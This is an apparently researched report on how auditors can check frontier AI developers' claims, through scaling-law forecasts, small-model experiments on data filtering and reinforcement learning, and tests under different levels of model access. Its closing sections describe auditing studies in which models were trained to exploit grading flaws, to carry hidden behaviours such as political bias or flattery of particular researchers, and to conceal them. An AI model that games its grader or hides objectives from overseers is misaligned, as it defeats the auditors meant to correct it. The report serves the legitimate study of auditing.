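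With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

Small models are very sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries at the smallest size have only a 28% chance of including one that good. A gap of 0.1 bits per character is also large, roughly 0.28 nats per token if a token has about four characters.

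Other choices mattered less than tuning, but some still improved the forecast considerably. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the squared error on the test models by 98%. The method of counting parameters, which researchers have argued about for years, made little difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found that the balance of model size and data recommended in the Chinchilla paper holds under a range of changes to the original analysis.

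The heavy tuning is affordable because only small models need it. Lourie and colleagues report that their smallest models train in under an hour on a single GPU, so 256 attempts would cost at most about $500 at $2 an hour. The auditor could try 256 combinations on each of the two lowest rungs of the ladder in the table and 16 on the middle one, then train the top two once each, using settings carried up from the lower rungs. This would cost about $1 million in total, or 0.15% of the price of the example run.

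However, tuning doesn't make it safe to extrapolate far beyond the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula several times to separate samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because the estimates of the floor E varied widely. Far from the data, the two penalties are small, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the estimate of E.

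Lourie and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared two positions for a network's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a manageable range. Fits that gave each design its own floor predicted that putting the layers after each block would eventually perform better, at sizes nobody had tested. When both designs shared a floor, the fits predicted that putting the layers before each block would stay ahead. The study used small runs to compare designs, whereas the auditor needs to predict an exact loss. The example model also has about 30,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in their fits.

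### Two forecasts for the example run

Two published fits to the Chinchilla runs give an idea of how uncertain a long extrapolation is. Hoffmann and colleagues reported these constants:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit from outside. They didn't have the original results, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper, reading each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. Their own fit was clearly better:

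L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two mistakes. The paper had rounded the constants too much, especially the exponent on D, and the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. Members of the original team confirmed the early stop. One clue was an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent describing how model size should grow with compute. Justifying that precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

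For the example run, N is 1e12 and D is 8e13. In the first formula, N^0.34 is about 12,000, so the penalty for limited size is 406.4/12,000, or 0.034 nats. Working out the other terms in the same way gives:

| Fit | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 1.78 |
| The same fit before rounding | 1.693 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 1.77 |
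| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 1.87 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, keeping five outliers | 1.89 | 0.034 | 0.007 | 1.93 |

Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had very little data for their model size and unusually high losses. The last row shows the forecast with those five runs added back to the other 240, which changes it by 0.06 nats.

Suppose the developer reports a loss of 1.80. That is slightly worse than the first formula predicts for the recipe but 0.07 nats better than the corrected formula predicts, even though both formulas describe the same set of experiments. An auditor using the corrected formula might suspect undisclosed compute.

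The gap of 0.09 nats between 1.78 and 1.87 is larger than the effects the auditor is looking for. If the developer had trained on 40 trillion tokens instead of 80 trillion, the loss would have been only 0.011 nats higher according to Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, and 0.005 higher according to the refit. With a tenth of the tokens, it would have been 0.048 or 0.023 higher. With a tenth of the tokens and a tenth of the parameters, and so a hundredth of the stated compute, it would have been 0.088 or 0.062 higher, still less than the gap.

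This test is unfair in some ways. Hoffmann and colleagues compared model sizes at nine compute budgets, the largest of which was 3e21 FLOP, and the example run is 160,000 times larger. They also noticed a slight curve in their results, with the smallest and largest models following different trends, but left it out of their formula.

The constants also apply only to one dataset and one tokenizer. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the same formula to 117 models trained on computer code and found a floor of 0.22 nats. With those constants, the forecast for the example run would be 0.23 nats. These values are lower because code is far more predictable than ordinary text, so an auditor can't borrow constants from a published paper. A different formula, Farseer, fitted the code results slightly better and gave a floor of zero.

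### Getting closer to the target

Most of the 0.09-nat gap comes from the floor. The auditor can cancel much of that uncertainty by measuring the loss of a fairly large model and using the formula only for the remaining drop. Suppose, for illustration, that the Chinchilla text stands in for the developer's data and the auditor trains the 32-billion-parameter top rung. The formulas then have to predict only how much further the loss falls between that rung and the full run. The published constants give 0.161 nats and the refit gives 0.119, so they now disagree by 0.043. A larger top rung brings them closer still:

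| Largest run the auditor trains | Its cost | Disagreement between the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.090 nats |
| 1/1,000 of the example run | $674,000 | 0.043 nats |
| 1/100 | $6.7 million | 0.025 nats |
| 1/10 | $67 million | 0.011 nats |

Even after spending $67 million, the auditor would be left with a disagreement as large as the effect of halving the data.

Experiments with real runs also support using small runs whose compute is close to the target run's. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) refitted the Chinchilla formula using only the lower-compute runs from Hoffmann and colleagues. The formula had described the full set well, but the refitted version poorly predicted the losses of the held-back runs, the largest of which used 50 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The errors grew with the difference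 in compute.

Part of the error comes from the formula. Li and Maddison's replacement treats the batch size and the number of steps separately, and it predicted losses better at up to 1,000 times the compute, though only for models of up to 2 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula in which the size and data terms interact. That formula barely beat the Chinchilla formula on distant forecasts from a full grid of runs, but it cut the error to about a sixth when fitted to an L-shaped selection of those runs. A better formula seems to help most when the auditor has to limit the number of runs.

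Forecasts across large gaps in compute have nevertheless succeeded. König and colleagues recount that in 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. The gap between the example run and the top rung of the ladder is equally large, but DeepSeek's model was much smaller and the company knew its own recipe perfectly.

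The Marin Community's forecast is stronger evidence because the team registered it before the result was known. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens, to within 0.2%. That figure is for the largest run only. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the team's average error was 0.018 nats across seven held-out runs of different sizes, compared with 0.149 for an ordinary Chinchilla fit. The paper's best method used a machine-learning model to correct the Chinchilla formula's errors. Its average error was 0.009 nats, rising to 0.032 on the largest run, but its designers already had the results to compare against.

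These are good forecasts, and an auditor with a complete recipe might match them. But an error of 0.009 nats is about as large as the effect of halving the example run's data.

One accurate forecast also doesn't guarantee that the next will be accurate. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other sets of constants that matched a ladder at least as well as the standard fit. They used four real ladders, including the Chinchilla runs and Marin's, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The compute required to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Part of this gap came from poor fitting, because the standard search had missed the best possible score by 2% to 180%. The rest remained because the data didn't determine a single curve.

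Their remedy is an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes, discards every box that can't contain a good fit, and reports the highest and lowest forecasts among those that remain. An auditor would do better to publish that range than a single number. The range still depends on the formula holding at full size, and König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models alone can't establish that. The auditor can hold back the top rung and predict it from the one below, but that tests a tenfold extrapolation, and the forecast for the example run needs a thousandfold one.

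### Reading a match or a mismatch

Suppose a good ladder lets the auditor defend a forecast to within 0.03 nats. If the reported loss were far below that forecast, something would be missing from the developer's account. The developer may have left out a technique that improves training, or the test text may have leaked into the training data. The run may also have been bigger than declared. If a developer carried out the example run but declared only 1e25 FLOP, with parameters and tokens scaled down equally, the true loss would be 0.05 to 0.07 nats lower than the declared run could reach. That gap is larger than the forecast's margin of error, so the auditor would have reason to recheck the chip records.

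A loss far above the forecast could mean the developer used less data or a smaller model than it declared. It could also mean the run went badly for innocent reasons, such as hardware faults or a poorly chosen learning rate.

The auditor's own mistakes can make the forecast too high or too low. If the tuning is equally poor on every rung, the forecast comes out too high. If it is poor only on the smallest models, the curve looks too steep and the forecast comes out too low. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask questions and check the ladder, but not proof of a false statement.

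If the forecast matches the reported loss, that loss is plausible for the stated recipe, but as with a full rerun, the developer may still have used a different recipe. With a forecast accurate to 0.03 nats, the auditor could catch a developer who had used a hundredth of the declared compute and might suspect one who had used a tenth, but could not detect that half the tokens were missing.

The developer could also have made up the reported loss, since anyone who can train the small models can calculate the loss the auditor will expect. To rule this out, the auditor has to measure the finished model's loss on text the developer hasn't seen, which requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

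## Predicting abilities and the effects of training choices from small runs

Most people outside the field care less about a model's loss than about whether it can write working software or help someone make a pathogen. An auditor can predict such abilities by again using the ladder of small models, giving each model the same tests and extrapolating the trend in their scores to the frontier model. The auditor can also test the effect of a training choice by training pairs of small models that differ only in that choice.

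### Two routes from small runs to a score

The loss is an average over all the text in a test set, and most of that text has nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns virology, and a model's average loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 2. This lowers its overall loss by 0.0001 nats, which is 1/300 of the 0.03-nat margin of a good forecast.

Models with similar losses can have quite different abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and by their scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Differences in post-training probably explain part of the mismatch.

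One way to forecast a score is still to go through the loss. The auditor forecasts the loss of the full run, then converts it into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L0)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the largest possible gain over that score, L0 is the loss at which the model has made half of that gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Errors in the loss cause errors in the forecast score. If the curve climbs from 34% to 91% as the loss falls from 2.2 to 1.8, an error of 0.03 nats near the middle shifts the forecast by almost 6 points.

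The other way is to skip the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores directly to training compute C:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1, and A and α are constants for each test. If Q is 50% at one budget and 60% at ten times that budget, the formula gives 69%, 76% and 82% for the next three tenfold increases. If the second score were 62%, the last forecast would be 85%, so a two-point error in the second score roughly doubles when the forecast is for a budget a thousand times larger.

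### How often the trends hold

Krajewski's team at Apple trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They fitted the direct formula to runs of up to 6e21 FLOP and used it to forecast the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The forecasts were off by 2 points on average, and by 5.6 points on a test of school mathematics. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the method that predicts loss first, then scores from loss, had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points.

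Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were noisy or showed no trend.

The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. On the question-answering test CoQA, one training dataset seemed better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on ten shared tasks and found that three scaled differently. On one of these, scores rose and fell in one group's results but improved steadily in the other's, perhaps because one group had offered the models fewer answer choices.

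These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe throughout, chose well-known benchmarks, and excluded from the fit any score less than 5 points above guessing. Lourie's group used a wider mix of tasks without filtering them, and some of the irregular trends may reflect too narrow a range of models. The 39% means that an auditor has to show a clean trend for each test before extending it, but it isn't a general success rate for forecasts.

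The difference in size between the small runs and the run being predicted is a bigger problem. At the example run's prices, the largest run in the Apple fit would cost about $8,400, and the example run is 80,000 times larger. Forecasts across large differences in compute have worked. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute, although some individual problems didn't follow the trend. But OpenAI had the full recipe and could choose which forecasts to publish.

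The Apple formula also covers only pretraining, and post-training can change a score a lot. An auditor who can query the finished model should run the test instead of forecasting the score. A forecast is most useful for spotting surprises. If the ladder predicts 50% and the developer reports 85%, the auditor has reason to ask about post-training and to look for the test questions in the training data.

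### Abilities that appear only at scale

For some abilities, small models can all score zero, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. For example, a task might take 20 steps, all of which the model must get right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts (0.7 to the power of 20). At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. On a test with 200 such tasks, the 70% model would most likely score zero, and so would any weaker model.

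If all five models in the ladder score zero, the curve through their scores is flat and predicts zero for the frontier model too. That forecast could be badly wrong. König and colleagues point out that, by definition, nobody can study an emergent behaviour with models below the size at which it emerges. Many abilities that worry regulators, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, consist of many dependent steps.

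Part of the remedy is to measure something that changes earlier. In the 20-step example, the success rate per step rises steadily while the score stays at zero. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called rBridge. A frontier model writes out a solution to each problem. The researchers then run the small model on that solution and record the probability it gives each token. They give more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident about, so that the reasoning counts for more than the formatting.

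On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was mostly noise and drifted slightly downwards as it trained on more data, while its loss on written solutions fell smoothly. Across six reasoning tests, Koh and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter model's rBridge score to predict the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

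However, they needed accuracy scores from the large models to learn how to convert one number into the other. They also applied a fitted relation to a second dataset, but only from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. For the example run, the auditor would need results from comparable models with about a trillion parameters.

Patel and colleagues extend the approach to 80 measures of how closely a model follows an expert's solution. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to forecast its scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. Forecasting directly from compute was barely better than forecasting through loss, unlike in the Apple experiments. An auditor with the example run's first 56 checkpoints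 could attempt the same forecast, but the evidence for this method comes from a single model and from multiple-choice questions, which are far easier than hazardous multi-step tasks.

### Ranking two recipes

An auditor can predict which of two recipes will do better more easily than either recipe's score, because errors that affect both forecasts equally cancel. If both forecasts are 8 points too high, the predicted difference is still correct.

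In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can predict which training dataset will work better for a larger model. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but were still wrong for about 60 of the 300 pairs.

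Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws across several sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than the simple ranking at one size. Predictions improved when they replaced the share of correct answers with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They could then predict the winner more than 80% of the time on several tests with 0.01% of the target model's compute.

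Koh and colleagues used the same collection of models but averaged over only two tests. Their measure, rBridge, matched the accuracy of the best earlier measures with 100 to 733 times less compute. Patel and colleagues got more than 85% of pairs right with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, whereas they would have needed more than a tenth to do as well with ordinary test scores. They report the best of their 80 measures, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

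For the example run, a hundred-thousandth of the compute costs $6,740. But the target model in all three studies had only about 1 billion parameters and would cost roughly $840 to train. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with 25 models of a trillion parameters each, so an auditor can't assume the same accuracy applies at the frontier.

Rankings can also flip. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes two datasets that swapped ranks after a slight increase in the small models' learning rate. An auditor who compares recipes at one convenient setting may only learn which recipe suits that setting. The auditor therefore has to do the same tuning that a loss forecast requires, and do it separately for each recipe.

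### What a small experiment can show about cause

Many safety claims, such as the claim that filtering removed a model's knowledge of virology, compare a model trained with some change to one trained without it. König and colleagues define the effect of the change as the difference between the average outcomes with and without it. The developer trained only one of the two frontier models, so the auditor has to estimate the outcome for the other.

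König and colleagues borrow a framework from the social sciences that separates four ways in which the estimate can fail. Applied to the virology claim, it looks like this:

| Type of validity | What the auditor has to ask | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the difference larger than the noise? | The filtered model scores 2 points lower, but so does a rerun with another random seed |
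| Internal | Did the filter cause the difference? | The filtered model also trained on less text |
| External | Does the result hold for the frontier model? | A small model learns nothing from the text that the filter missed, but a large one does |
| Construct | Do the change and the test match the claim? | The test asks for textbook facts, while the claim is about practical help |

Training small models from scratch solves most of these problems. The auditor can hold everything but the filter constant, repeat the runs with new seeds, and apply the developer's real filter. The main weakness is that small models alone can't show whether the results hold for larger ones.

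An auditor could avoid the change of size by experimenting on the full-size model, but would then have to replace the training choice with one that needs less compute, which can distort the result. For example, privacy researchers often test whether a model memorizes personal records during pretraining by fine-tuning a finished model on such records several times over, then trying to extract them. In pretraining, the model typically sees a record once and often forgets it if it came early. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so König and colleagues conclude that these experiments tend to overstate leakage.

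Fine-tuning tends to overstate how much private data a model leaks, so an auditor who relied on it could wrongly accuse an honest developer. The same bias makes a clean result more convincing. If the model leaks nothing after several fine-tuning passes over the records, a single pass early in pretraining is unlikely to have caused a leak.

Comparing existing public models costs even less, but the auditor can be less sure that a training choice caused the differences between them. Suppose ten models trained on filtered data score lower on virology tests than ten trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models may also be newer, come from different companies, or have been trained on less scientific text. With so few well-documented models, the auditor can't adjust for all these differences.

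### Testing a data filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) ran nearly the experiment an auditor would want, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. One filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtered models trained on some documents twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

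The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This ignorance withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A developer can therefore be truthful in saying that its model doesn't know something, even if the model can still help a user who supplies the documents.

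Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Their models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. For each filtered model, they calculated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same loss on medical text. The gap in compute grew with model size, whether they filtered individual tokens or whole documents. At the largest size, the unfiltered model needed a 7,000th of the filtered model's compute with token filtering and about a 30th with document filtering.

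That trend matters because there is a good argument for expecting the opposite. Suppose one token in 10,000 is hazardous and the filter misses 5% of those tokens. A training run of 550 billion tokens would then include about 2.8 million hazardous ones, while the example model's run would include 400 million, more than O'Brien's team used when they tried to restore the knowledge. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example.

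In Rathi and Radford's experiments, however, the gap widened even though the larger models also trained on more text, so more medical tokens must have got through the imperfect filter. This is encouraging, but the example model has more than 500 times as many parameters as their largest one, and it might infer missing facts from neighbouring fields in a way that small models can't.

An auditor could repeat the experiment with the developer's own filter. Six runs on the 10-billion-parameter rung, three with the filter and three without, would cost about $404,000. Six more on the 3.2-billion-parameter rung would add $40,000 and show whether the gap grows with model size. The total is less than 0.1% of the example run's price. The developer would have to provide a sample of the unfiltered data, and it may be reluctant to if the removed text is dangerous.

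If the filtered models had as much knowledge as the unfiltered ones, the developer's explanation would be in serious doubt. If they had clearly less, the auditor could conclude that the filter works at those sizes and probably reduced the frontier model's knowledge too. To claim that the filter removed the knowledge entirely, the developer would also need tests of the finished model. Those tests alone couldn't show that the filter was responsible, because refusal training might be hiding the knowledge.

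### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Scores during reinforcement learning usually rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this with an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of compute C, R0 is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

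In one study, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of the run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Based on three repeats of a shorter run, the uncertainty in the performance ceiling estimated by the curve was about 2 points either way.

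Early scores alone can be misleading, because some methods learn fast but level off early. For example, two methods might both start at 20%, with B equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 2,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 60% but needs 8,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the faster method leads by 40% to 33%. Their scores are equal at 16,000, and at 50,000 the slower method leads by 54% to 49%. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in their experiments and could often predict them by fitting the curve.

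They measured success on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested other subjects. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

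They also compared the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, then diverged. The model trained on mathematics alone followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. An auditor with only the early data could not have known which formula would better predict the rest of the run.

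With the developer's log of scores, an auditor could apply the same method to a frontier model. If the example developer spent 3.75% of its pretraining compute on reinforcement learning, the share that Khatri and colleagues give for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, this stage would take about 12.6 million H100-hours. The auditor could fit a curve to the first half of the scores and check whether the second half follows it. An unexplained jump would be a reason to ask whether the developer changed the problems, the grader or the settings. A smooth curve would be weaker evidence, because a developer could invent a log with the same formula.

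Neither study shows how to predict a large model's results from a small model's. Both extrapolate from a run of the same model, and Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find laws that cover model size. The choice of starting model can even reverse the side effects of training. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model identical training in mathematics, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects. So if an auditor used a small model from another family to test a developer's claim that reinforcement learning made its frontier model more honest, even the direction of the effect could be wrong.

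## Testing the finished model under different levels of access

An auditor who can test the finished model doesn't have to extrapolate from smaller models. What the tests can reveal depends on the access the developer grants, which can range from typing questions into a chat window to working with the weights in a guarded room at the developer's offices.

### What each level of access adds

| Level of access | New tests | Claims they bear on | What the developer exposes |
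|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Ability tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Abilities, behaviour | Answers that a rival could train on |
| Token probabilities | Loss on fresh text, chance of rare answers | Reported loss, identity | Some of the model's dimensions |
| Raw reasoning | Reading how the model approached a task | Whether a low score means inability | Worked solutions, which are valuable training data |
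| Internal activations | Classifiers that look for signs of lying or bias | Honesty, hidden objectives | Clues for reconstructing parts of the network |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model to stop refusing | "The model can't do this" | Ways to remove the safeguards |
| Full weights on the premises | Guided searches for failures, exact hashes | Identity, absence of hidden triggers | The whole model |

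With text access alone, the auditor can rerun the developer's ability tests at little cost. Putting a million prompts of 1,000 tokens each through the example model takes 2e21 FLOP, or about $2,800 at the usual rates. Generating long answers uses chips less efficiently and might cost ten times as much. The bigger difficulty is that filters may block a question before it reaches the model, and refusal training may hide abilities the model has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes two extras at this level: switching the filters off, and a "helpful-only" version of the model that the developer hasn't trained to refuse.

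Token probabilities make the measurements much more precise. An auditor who can only sample answers needs about 2,400 of them to establish that a model answers "yes" 60% of the time, give or take 2 points. With the probabilities, one query is enough. The gain is larger for rare answers. If an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.25, the model gives it about once in a million attempts, but the auditor can calculate that figure from a single pass. The figure covers only that exact wording, though, and a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways.

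Token probabilities also let the auditor check whether the developer made up its reported loss. The auditor runs the finished model and the ladder of small models on the same fresh text, then compares the finished model's loss with the ladder's forecast. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of about 3 nats, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.003 nats, a tenth of a good forecast's margin of error. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the auditor would use more than a million.

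Developers have a reason to withhold these numbers, which can reveal a model's width, the number of internal values its last layer turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the width is 20,000, the lists of scores vary in at most 20,000 independent directions however many prompts an outsider tries, and counting those directions reveals the width. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that several major providers removed or restricted an interface feature after researchers used it to reconstruct the full scores. As of March 2025, OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic's showed none.

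Raw reasoning, the working a model writes before its answer, can help an auditor tell whether the model tried and failed or declined to try, which a score of zero doesn't show. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that a model's account of its own decision often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Casper and colleagues use political flattery as an example of how they can help an auditor. An auditor who sees only text has to try many conversations and look for answers that pander to the user's politics. An auditor who also sees activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier the auditor trains does better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent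 the user's politics and so can't be adapting its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations without flattery, though a better classifier might still detect the user's politics.

Fine-tuning helps test the developer's claim that it filtered out virology knowledge, because refusals might be hiding that knowledge. The auditor trains the model on a modest amount of relevant text and tests it again. Training the example model on 300 million tokens, as many as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood, would take 1.8e21 FLOP and cost about $2,500. If the knowledge appears almost immediately, the model probably had it already.

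With the full weights, the auditor can also calculate gradients with respect to the input. These show which changes to a prompt would most raise the probability of a given bad answer, so the auditor can search for failures without guessing. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may provoke a hidden behaviour without finding the phrase that triggers it. The developer has reason to worry about the weights being copied at this level of access, since the example model's weights take up 2 terabytes and would fit on one portable drive.

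Charnock and colleagues group these methods slightly differently, into three levels of access. Black-box access covers text and raw reasoning. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, limited access to activations, and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data. White-box access adds gradients and full control over activations. They treat information about the model and time for testing separately, since deep access is of little use to an auditor who has no time to build tests for it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

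### The argument over black-box audits

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than submit text and read the output. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit. Because nobody can try every input, the results depend heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. With such limited access, the auditor also can't examine the filters separately from the model. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. They wanted auditors to have white-box access, as well as what they call outside-the-box access, meaning code, data, documentation and internal test results.

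*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works for any model design, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper calls black-box access the necessary minimum, which doesn't contradict Casper's group, though the two disagree about when an auditor needs more.

Developers have resisted giving auditors more access. Casper and colleagues report that Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. They consider the claim unsubstantiated. The companies' worries about trade secrets and theft are harder to dismiss. Apollo Research, one of the groups behind Casper and colleagues' paper, accepts in its summary, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*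 (2024), that an outsider with the weights could steal them, then misuse or publish them.

Several compromises would let an auditor use a model's internals without taking a copy:

- The developer runs the auditor's code on its own servers and returns only the results.
- The auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones.
- The auditor works in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work at the plants they inspect.
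- Contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues point out that some harmless-looking outputs, such as the products of weights and activations, could allow someone to reconstruct a model's weights. They leave open how to design an interface that gives auditors flexible access while keeping the weights secure. They also note that developers regularly try to hire researchers from competitors, so a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to its secrets than auditors are.

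Access alone doesn't make an audit trustworthy if the developer chooses everything the auditor sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

### Does deeper access find more?

Researchers can test how access affects an audit by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its grading and conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited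 to ordinary API access failed.

The result favours deeper access, but it comes from one model and one team's failure. The game also can't show how much of the advantage came from the weights and how much from the training data, which a developer may be just as unwilling to share.

In AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was further trained not to confess it. The investigator was an AI based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rather than a human team. It made 16 attempts at questioning each version with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

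With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. One of the best tools raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied fragments of plain text for the target to continue outside the chat format. Tools that used the target's activations did worse than the best text-based ones, and one meant to make the target more honest lowered success to 22.3%.

One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the activation tools helped. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model repeatedly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue.

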